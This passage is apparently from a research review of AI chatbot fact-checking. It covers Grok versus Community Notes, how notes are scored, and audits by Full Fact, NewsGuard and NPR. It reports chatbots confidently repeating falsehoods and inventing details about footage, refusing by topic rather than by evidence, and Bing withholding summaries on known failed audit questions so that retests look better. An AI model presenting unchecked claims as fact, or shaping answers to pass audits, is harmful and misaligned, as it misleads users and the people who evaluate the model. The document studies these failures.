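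Some displayed notes also contradict Grok. Among the posts that Grok called true, 152 had a displayed note, and a few had more than one. Claude classified 57.3% of these notes as saying that the post's central claim was false, so either Grok or the note was wrong. Another 37.4% did not dispute the central claim but objected to the framing, added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that the claim was out of date. In those cases, Grok's verdict may have been correct but still misled the user.

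Despite these errors, comparing Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers gives developers an idea of the size of the base-rate problem described earlier. Of the posts Grok rated true or false, it called 51.4% true. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8.0% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". The 51.4% figure is only an estimate, because it comes from a model's verdicts.

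Grok's errors matter because people who believe its accurate answers will probably believe many of its wrong ones too. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

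### Grok during the 2026 Middle East conflict

Grok's answers about breaking news can depend on whether a person has already checked the claims. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations between February 28, 2026, when a US–Israeli coalition attacked Iran, and April 8, when a ceasefire took effect. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times the day before the attack, 147 times on the day of the attack and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire, the total had reached 560 mentions in 17 languages.

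Many of these replies were about a missile that hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war and killed 160 children and five staff. Some users claimed that footage of the aftermath came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok then cited Factnameh's findings to users who asked whether the images were real.

This shows that a chatbot can spread a good fact-check quickly and in many languages. The study covers only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so we can't infer from it how accurate Grok was during the war. ASL19 also reports that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. Before Factnameh traced the footage, the best answer would have been that nobody had yet confirmed where it was filmed.

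A chatbot can also miss a fact-check that exists. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' crawlers from their websites, and 22.6% did not know whether they did. When a chatbot says it found no fact-check, it may simply have been unable to open the page. A developer can log blocked pages and have the chatbot mention them.

### How Community Notes scores a note

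Any contributor can propose a note on a post, and other contributors rate it "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the system under its original name, explains how software turns these ratings into a score. The model predicts the rating that a particular rater will give a particular note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
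- i_u is the rater's generosity, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the raters' viewpoints and generosity. This is the score that decides whether X displays the note.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, with zero in the middle.

The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings it has. It needs no data on how anyone votes, but Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the raters' positions closely follow political ideology, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that f_u × f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model can therefore attribute one-sided support to a shared viewpoint rather than to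 the note's quality.

Suppose that μ is 0.3 and that 20 equally generous raters judge two notes. Sixteen of the raters are on the left, at −1, and four are on the right, at +1. Before any adjustment for the number of ratings, the results are:

| | Left-leaning raters who say "helpful" | Right-leaning raters who say "helpful" | All "helpful" ratings | Note's position (f_n) | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
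| Note A | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 16 of 20 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 15 of 20 | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the right, which matches the ratings. Note A has more "helpful" ratings than note B, but its score is less than half of note B's because all its support comes from one side.

X displays a note only if its score is at least 0.40. In the original system, a score of −0.08 or lower made a note "not helpful", and scores in between got the label "needs more ratings". *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists further conditions, including a note position between −0.5 and 0.5. A note's status can change for two weeks before X locks it.

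The software also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, so that a handful of enthusiasts can't get a note displayed. Laprevotte shows that the effect is roughly that of adding nine imaginary ratings of zero:

score = average × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the average is the mean rating after subtracting the baseline, the raters' generosity and the effect of viewpoint. Note B's average is 0.45, so with 20 ratings its score is 0.45 × 20 / 28.97, or about 0.31. At the same average, it would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40. A note that every rater found helpful would have an average of 0.7 in this example and would need 12 ratings to reach 0.40.

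Both notes would be labelled "needs more ratings", but the label is accurate only for note B. If later ratings of note A followed the same pattern, its score would never rise above 0.20.

A note's score measures whether people with different viewpoints find it helpful. A score of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance that the note is right, and it can't be compared with the thresholds in Chow's rule. An inaccurate note can pass if both sides believe it, and one side's dislike can keep an accurate note from passing.

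### How rarely a note appears

Wack and Warren matched the posts that people had asked Grok about with X's public record of every note. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the 29,294 posts, and X was displaying a note on 3.3% (968 posts).

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with a recovered answer or displayed note | 24,439 (83%) | 968 (3.3%) |
| Median delay | 59 seconds after a question | 7.3 hours after the first question |
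| Who usually sees the result | Mainly the person who asked | Everyone who sees the post |
| Can confirm that a post is accurate | Yes | No |

Only 55 of the 968 posts had a displayed note before anyone in the sample asked Grok about them. Contributors wrote the median first note half an hour after the first question, so most of the delay seems to come from waiting for ratings. Contributors favoured popular posts. Posts with a written note received 33.6% of all the likes in the sample, but those with a displayed note received only 5.3%.

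Bobek and colleagues found a similarly small overlap in 2025. Of 69,157 posts on which users had called Grok for any purpose, 4.9% received a note of any kind. Among posts that someone had asked Grok to verify, about 10% received a note and 2.2% received one that raters approved. When an approved note appeared, a user had already called Grok in 85.7% of cases. They therefore see Grok as an early complement to Community Notes rather than a replacement.

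Other evidence suggests that Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. In January 2026 Indicator, a publication on digital deception, described a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected Community Notes activity without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, note requests, contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below that projection. Bobek and colleagues found no link between how often users called Grok on a post and whether the post got an approved note, but this doesn't rule out a decline across the platform. Neither study is an experiment, so something else may have caused the shortfall. If Grok did cause it, its quick answers to individuals are reducing the number of ratings available for notes that would help everyone else.

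### What readers can infer when no note appears

A post without a note may be accurate or unnoticed, like a claim that fact-checkers never wrote about. It may also have a good proposed note that too few people have rated, or one that raters disagree about. Ordinary users see no note in any of these cases, so they can't tell them apart.

Readers can infer almost nothing about whether a post is true from the absence of a note. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok called false and 1.6% of those it called true. If Grok's verdicts are taken as a rough stand-in for the truth, 51.4% of all the posts were true, compared with 52.8% of those without a displayed note. The second figure would have risen only to 53.6% even if every displayed note had been on a false post. A displayed note is much more informative, since Grok called about 81% of the posts with one false.

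Most notes stay undecided. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that 88.5% of notes stayed at "needs more ratings", either because too few people rated them or because raters with different viewpoints didn't agree. No study cleanly separates the two causes, but a shortage of ratings is clearly common. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every condition except the score and found that 33.7% had good enough ratings but needed more of them.

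Those ratings often never come. Among such notes that were at least 180 days old, 68.8% received no ratings from established raters after their first three days. For many notes the process has in effect ended, although the label "Needs more ratings" suggests that a decision is still coming.

Raters are also less likely to rate notes on claims that are hard to check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, asked 382 people how difficult it would be to fact-check 2,250 posts about vaccines, each with at least one proposed note. X displayed a note on 9.3% of the posts judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those judged hardest. Contributors had written about as many notes on the hard posts as on the easy ones, but the notes on hard posts received fewer ratings. This was mainly because fewer people rated them helpful; the number of "not helpful" ratings did not clearly change.

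Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid the effort that harder claims require. Notes on those claims also had fewer links and more complaints about missing points, so weaker notes may explain part of the gap. People who rated the same post also agreed very little about how hard it was to check. The pattern is still worrying because people found the harder claims more believable, so notes are least likely to appear where they would help readers most. Posts that were both hard to check and plausible had a displayed note only 4.6% of the time.

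Readers can learn more from disagreement among raters than from a lack of ratings, but still not much about the claim. Disagreement shows that people with different viewpoints have looked at the note and reacted differently. They may dispute the evidence, or one side may dislike the note's tone or conclusion. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined notes that X displayed and later removed. After these notes became visible, support grew among raters with similar viewpoints and fell among those with different ones. A note's removal therefore doesn't show that someone has disproved it.

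X could add a line under a post to explain why it has no note, either because too few people have rated the proposed notes or because raters disagree about them. But any qualified contributor can propose a note, and contributors had proposed notes calling the post misleading on 10.0% of the posts that Grok called true. If the line appeared after every proposal, one person could cast doubt on an accurate post, so X would need to wait for a minimum number of raters from both sides before showing it.

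It would also have to leave out the text of the note. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post he later deleted.

Another option is to display good notes sooner. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already displayed. In a simulation on 857,256 past notes, this rule added 35,945 notes, and a broad sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system displayed. But the rule selected only 75.4% of the notes that X had approved, so using it in place of X's system would have withheld the rest.

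### Why X never displays a note that confirms a post

Contributors who write a note must classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and X displays only the first kind. Wack and Warren confirmed this by reading the scoring code, which excludes "not misleading" notes whatever their ratings. X stopped giving these notes a status in March 2022, after raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It later resumed rating them and says it plans to make them eligible for display.

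Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on 1,557 of the posts in the sample, and X displayed none. Raters called these notes helpful more often than notes that criticised a post (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). Wack and Warren argue that X should test displaying confirming notes that meet the same standards as other notes, because people who doubt an accurate post now get no help from the system.

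Their data give a reason for caution. Of the confirming notes on posts that Grok judged true or false, 1,046 were on posts it called true and 1,037 on posts it called false. The confirming notes on the posts it called false had a slightly higher share of "helpful" ratings. Some of Grok's verdicts are wrong, and the full scoring model might reject notes that a simple count of ratings would favour. But a wrong confirmation does more harm than no note, because it gives a false post an official-looking endorsement. X could reasonably set a higher threshold for confirming notes than for critical ones.

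### AI-written notes and human raters

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes. The arrangement follows *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them.

AI's share of the visible notes has grown quickly. CJR put it at 5% to 10% in autumn 2025, and Indicator at about 18% in early January 2026. By June, one system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of the notes that raters approved, according to Miller and colleagues, who built it and work on Community Notes for X's owner.

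The Community Writer runs on Grok models, including one trained to write notes, yet it abstains far more often than Grok does in replies. It can decline to write if a post doesn't need context or if it can't find good enough sources. Other models then reject most of the drafts, and the system deletes notes that seem likely to fail. From the largest stream of candidate posts in June 2026, it considered 116,599 posts, drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Raters approved notes on 946, or 0.8% of the posts considered. Many of the posts considered were probably accurate, so the low rate doesn't reflect caution alone. Still, the figures show that how often a model gives a public verdict depends heavily on the system its developers build around it.

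Human raters are the last filter, and they catch errors. CJR found AI-written notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term, and raters kept them from appearing. But raters judge helpfulness, and X trains the Community Writer to produce notes they will find helpful. A system trained this way may learn to sound neutral and well sourced as well as to be accurate, so a developer would need to check accuracy separately.

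Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI notes on average. The advantage was about ten percentage points among raters in the political centre and smaller towards both extremes, especially on the right. But X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later, because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and they had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes came out slightly ahead, so their lower display rate was at least partly due to having fewer ratings.

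AI can write notes much faster than X can find people to rate them. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer uses ratings efficiently, producing 52% of approved notes with 22% of the ratings. Among posts with an approved note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. They infer that people saw no need to write an alternative, though in some cases perhaps nobody else had looked at the claim closely.

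The two systems also become less independent as AI writes more of the notes. Grok models may have done the research for both a Grok reply and a displayed note, so when the two agree, a user may wrongly think that separate sources have confirmed the answer. The human ratings are still a separate check on the note, as long as the raters open its sources and don't ask Grok whether it is right.

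## Audits of chatbots by fact-checkers and journalists

Auditors choose questions and establish the answers before putting the same questions to several chatbots, and people then grade the replies. Researchers who study Grok's replies on X, by contrast, have to work out afterwards whether each one was right. An audit's results depend heavily on which questions the auditors pick and on how the graders treat replies that are partly right or give no verdict.

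Whether a chatbot should refuse also depends on how the request is worded. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with innocent, leading and "malign actor" prompts. For the bribery claim, these might be "Did the minister take a bribe?", "Why did the minister take a bribe?" and "Write a news report about the minister's bribe". Refusing is a sensible response to the third request but a poor one to the first.

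### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report from a benchmark that will run for at least a year. Staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They then graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on five criteria:

- Factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly.
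- Transparency: the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- Civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

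Models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. The models attributed claims to sources unevenly and gave inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day catches errors that a single test would probably miss. If it answers wrongly one day in seven, an auditor who asks once has a six in seven chance of missing the error. But auditors also have to check that consistent answers are up to date. A model that repeats last year's benefit rate for ten weeks is consistent but wrong, because its answer should have changed on the day the rate did.

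### Rules that differ across the UK

Several models also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. For example, prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while many adults in England pay a charge. A chatbot that answers "you have to pay" would be wrong for a user in Cardiff.

As with the drinking-age claim, the chatbot should give a separate answer for each place rather than abstain. A confidence threshold wouldn't reliably catch the error. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so if users are spread in the same way, the English answer would pass an 80% threshold despite being wrong for everyone outside England.

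The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has tested 11 models on a much larger set of questions about public services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) describes the 22,066 questions and answers, which the researchers generated from the government's website. The models rarely said they didn't know an answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Abstaining more often would help when a model doesn't know a rule, but not when it gives the English rule and leaves out the Welsh one.

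### Asking before and after the fact-check

In February 2026 Full Fact began a separate trial using false claims it was about to write about. Before each article came out, a reporter put a neutral question about the claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, then asked again after publication. In August Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after it. Some entries cover several models, so the totals by model are higher:

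| Model | Listed errors before publication | Listed errors after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

These are counts and not error rates, because Full Fact did not report how many questions each model answered correctly.

Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 were about images or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as being from Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a street name and the date an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted it.

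OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. That may explain some of the mistakes, but a model that can't open a video should tell the user. Making chatbots more suspicious wouldn't be enough, since Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. As with the Minab footage, a chatbot can say that nobody has confirmed the location yet and give details of any earlier copies it found.

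After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer, and several corrections elsewhere cited the articles. Some answers didn't improve. Grok still identified a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. It also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then stated that he was not the mayor.

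Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The first point is fair, at least for the older models. The retest is less persuasive because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, by which time fact-checks had been published. It can't show what the website would have told someone who asked on the first day.

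### Chatbots, AI summaries and search results

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran with NewsGuard. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. Three of the search engines produced enough AI summaries to analyse.

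NPR checked whether each AI answer began correctly, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a "debunk", and one that did none was a complete failure. Anything else was "muddled", which NPR also treated as a kind of failure.

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time on average. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six challenged the question. AI summaries did worse overall. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

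To compare AI answers with ordinary search results, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This test was lenient, because one good link was enough to pass even if few users would have clicked on it. Chatbots still failed less often than search results, while AI summaries failed more often.

A caveat can come too late in a chatbot's answer. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point* and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. The caveat was also too weak, because *Le Point* had never reported the story, which came from a video impersonating the magazine. ChatGPT did better on a petition against Taiwan's president. It pointed out that the reported number of signatures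 seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data, which helps readers judge how far to trust the number even if nobody knows the real one.

Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and it no longer shows one for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. Withholding summaries may be an improvement, because the links were safer than the summaries in this test. But blocking known failures also makes Bing look better when someone repeats the test, without making it safer on new questions.

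### Did fewer refusals cause more errors?

NewsGuard has audited leading chatbots repeatedly since 2024. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026. That is the latest rate on NewsGuard's public pages, although it ran another audit in May.

The best-known change came earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that false claims rose from 18% of responses in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals and other non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The table adds two months from NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last row is selective accuracy, calculated from the rows above:

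| | August 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 28% | 20% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Debunks as a share of answers given | 74% | 68% | 79% | 65% |

Whether the chatbots got worse over the year depends on how harmful a repeated falsehood is compared with a refusal. NewsGuard (2025) also gives a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35%. Per 100 questions, the chatbots repeated 18 falsehoods and refused 31 times in 2024, while in 2025 they repeated 35 falsehoods and never refused. The 2025 chatbots were therefore worse if a repeated falsehood does more than about 1.8 times (31/17) as much harm as a refusal, which is probably true for most political rumours.

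NewsGuard calls the change a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions in the same period, and then treated unreliable sites as credible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes also made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts, which is consistent with the rise in debunks from 51% to 65%.

Fewer refusals must account for some of the rise in false claims, because a chatbot that doesn't answer can't repeat a falsehood, but they don't account for all of it. In July 2025 the chatbots declined only 5% of the time, yet their selective accuracy was higher than a year earlier. From July to August non-responses fell by five points and false claims rose by 15, so at least ten points of that rise must have another cause. NewsGuard used new claims each month, and August's may have been harder. Fewer refusals also don't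 explain the change in Perplexity, which had no refusals in August 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Perplexity debunked every claim that month and repeated almost half of the claims a year later.

Poor sources are probably part of the explanation. In NPR's test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which web search alone was not enough for reliable fact-checking, but carefully selected evidence helped. NewsGuard's monthly totals can't separate the causes. An auditor could do so by giving one model the same claims four times, once under each combination of search on or off and abstention allowed or forbidden.

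Some earlier refusals were based on the subject of the question rather than the strength of the evidence. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that before the British general election of July 2024, Gemini often declined questions about it, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. A ban on a subject blocks easy questions along with hard ones. Developers could drop such bans and still have their systems abstain when a search finds only weak sources.

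### Hard questions, small samples and interested graders

Chatbots do much better on ordinary news. In February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reports, and the best scored above 95%, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. Multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones, and average scores on Hindi news were only 79.3%. Even so, NewsGuard's 28% error rate is for false claims that were spreading at the time, so it would be a mistake to apply it to everything people ask.

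An audit's failure rate can depend as much on how it defines failure as on which questions it asks. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the American midterm elections is flawed, but it counts partisan slant and citations of state-controlled media as flaws, as well as factual errors. Only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

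The samples are often small. NewsGuard's recent audits test ten claims, using 30 prompts for each chatbot. In August 2025, Claude's error rate was 10% (three wrong answers) and Gemini's was 16.67% (five). A difference of two answers on ten claims is too small to rank them.

The graders also have their own interests. NewsGuard supplies data for fine-tuning chatbots and building safeguards, so it benefits if developers believe their chatbots have a problem. Full Fact argues that chatbots can't replace fact-checkers, and more than 45 organisations have used its own AI software, according to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*. These interests are a good reason to publish the questions and answers so that others can regrade them, even though they don't make the grades wrong. Full Fact includes its questions and benchmark answers in an appendix, and NewsGuard offers researchers sample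 prompts on request.

As evidence about when a chatbot should abstain, these audits are limited more by their choice of claims than by the graders' interests. NewsGuard tests only "provably false" claims, and the test with NPR used only false narratives, so a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score on both. NewsGuard also counts a non-response as a failure, even though it tests claims in the month they spread, when a chatbot may find little reliable reporting and "I can't confirm this yet" could be the best answer. An audit could credit that answer if it included true and unsettled claims and saved the sources each chatbot could find at the time.

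## Experiments on how readers respond to uncertain verdicts

Whether "I can't confirm this yet" is a good answer depends partly on what people believe after reading it. Researchers have tested this by showing people claims with different verdicts. Most studies use headlines already known to be true or false and measure discernment, which is the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. A useful verdict raises discernment. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones has a discernment of 20 points.

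### ChatGPT's uncertainty in 2023

The experiment that raised the most direct doubts about uncertain AI verdicts used a model that is now very old. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judge 20 true and 20 false political headlines. It called 18 of the false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the true headlines, it got three right, called four false and was unsure about 13. It therefore gave a definite verdict on 62.5% of the headlines (its coverage), and 84% of those verdicts were correct (its selective accuracy). *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts every "unsure" as an error and puts the same model's accuracy at 52%.

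DeVerna and colleagues then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Compared with people who saw no fact-check, those who had to see ChatGPT's answers were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it had called false. They were also 9.12 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about. Their overall discernment fell by 4.5 points, but the drop was not statistically significant.

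The 9.12-point rise in belief is weaker evidence against abstaining than it appears, because it comes from only two headlines and its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16 points. Belief in the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about did not change significantly.

The wording of ChatGPT's unsure answers may have contributed. They often included "It is possible that" before saying that it had no information, and a reader could take that as mild support. ChatGPT also called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so "unsure" may have looked good by comparison. The model had no search tool, and Snopes had already debunked the false headlines, so the uncertainty reflected a gap in the model's knowledge rather than in the evidence.

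Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points in the same study, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. But the human checks always began with the right verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, while ChatGPT gave the right verdict on barely half of the headlines, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of correct verdicts than of people's attitudes to AI.

### A newer chatbot that can answer "Unverifiable"

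The closest newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), used GPT-5.1 with live web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite at least three sources. One version drew on left-leaning news sites and the other on right-leaning ones. Everyone in the first experiment used both versions, while people in the second chose one.

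The table gives the average change in trust:

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts helped, as they did in Renault and colleagues' experiment with Grok and Perplexity. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, the opposite of what happened with GPT-3.5. Their effect on true headlines changed direction between the studies and was not always significant.

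These averages give a rough estimate of A/W, the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from a wrong verdict. For false headlines in the first study, a correct verdict lowered trust by 0.78 and "Unverifiable" lowered it by 0.49, so the loss from abstaining was 0.29. A wrong verdict raised trust by 0.45, so the loss was 1.23. A/W was therefore about 24% in the first study, and it was 17% in the second. For true headlines, the same calculation gives 83% and 43%.

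A clearly labelled abstention had most of the benefit of a debunk when the headline was false, but did real harm when it was true. Silence about a false rumour may be harmful, as the theory of abstention assumes, but labelling the rumour "Unverifiable" is not the same as staying silent. The estimate is uncertain because the chatbot labelled most headlines correctly, so there were few abstentions to average. The headlines it couldn't verify may also have differed from the rest, and no group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot.

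### "Lack of evidence" reads almost like "false"

Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, avoided known answers by using ten claims that Snopes had rated "Unproven". They recruited 11,145 Americans aged 18 to 36. Each person rated one claim from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), saw one of five invented fact-checking results or none, and rated the claim again. Besides "Mostly True" and "Mostly False", there were three inconclusive results:

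- "Mixed Evidence" meant that fact-checkers' ratings covered the whole scale.
- "Divided Evidence" meant that they were sharply split between true and false.
- "Lack of Evidence" meant that they had too little information to judge.

People who saw "Lack of Evidence" ended up 0.21 points lower than those who saw no result, close to the average for "Mostly False". "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no clear difference. So readers reacted differently to missing evidence and conflicting evidence, which Snopes' "Unproven" label combines. The experiment didn't test the word "unproven", so its effect could be closer to that of either kind of label.

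Nobody knew whether the claims were true, so the result can't show whether readers ended up better informed. Lower belief would be reasonable for a rumour like the one about Ukraine's list of bribed politicians, but less so for an accusation of a secret bribe. The finding supports the worry that readers take "no evidence" as a milder "false", even when the fact-checker didn't mean it that way.

It may also be hard to persuade readers who doubt a claim that it is true. Park and colleagues found that among people who initially believed a claim, "Mostly False" lowered the rating by 0.82 compared with no result. Among those who initially doubted it, "Mostly True" raised the rating by only 0.59. They measured existing doubts, not doubts caused by an earlier label, but a fact-checker who upgrades a claim from "unproven" to "true" could meet the same resistance.

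People are less sure of an inconclusive verdict even when they reach it themselves. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 participants checked claims against data. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 for "unverifiable" verdicts and 6.6 for "verified" ones. A person can be quite certain that a dataset doesn't settle a claim, so some participants may have treated "unverifiable" as a weak guess about the claim instead of a firm statement about the data.

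### Effects on other claims

Cameron Martel led a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which putting clear warning labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*).

But labelling some false headlines can also make unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this in 2020, according to Wack and Warren's summary, and called it the implied truth effect. A reader who sees warnings on some headlines may assume that someone has checked the others too. Fact-checkers often drop a claim without comment, which allows that mistake. Saying explicitly that "nobody has settled this" could prevent it.

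Some interventions against misinformation also reduce belief in true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw one simulated social media post, or none in the control group, and then rated true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of the interventions lowered belief in both the false and the true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant. Only the United States had a follow-up survey, and the effects there had disappeared a week later. In an *Author Correction* (2024), the researchers added their funding from Meta to their declaration of competing interests.

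A small drop in belief in true claims can outweigh a larger drop in belief in false ones, because most of what people read is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone reads 95 true claims and five false ones. An intervention that lowers belief by 20 percentage points for false claims and two for true ones would, on average, prevent one false belief and lead the reader to reject about two true claims.

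This side effect doesn't always occur. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an experiment with 749 people in which those given a full briefing on misinformation believed false claims less than those given none (2.80 versus 3.03 on a seven-point scale). Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1. Confirming accurate claims may also help, since Wack and Warren cite evidence that it strengthens belief in them. A chatbot that can confirm true claims as readily as it rejects false ones has an advantage here over Community Notes, which never displays a confirmation.

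### Stated uncertainty and trust

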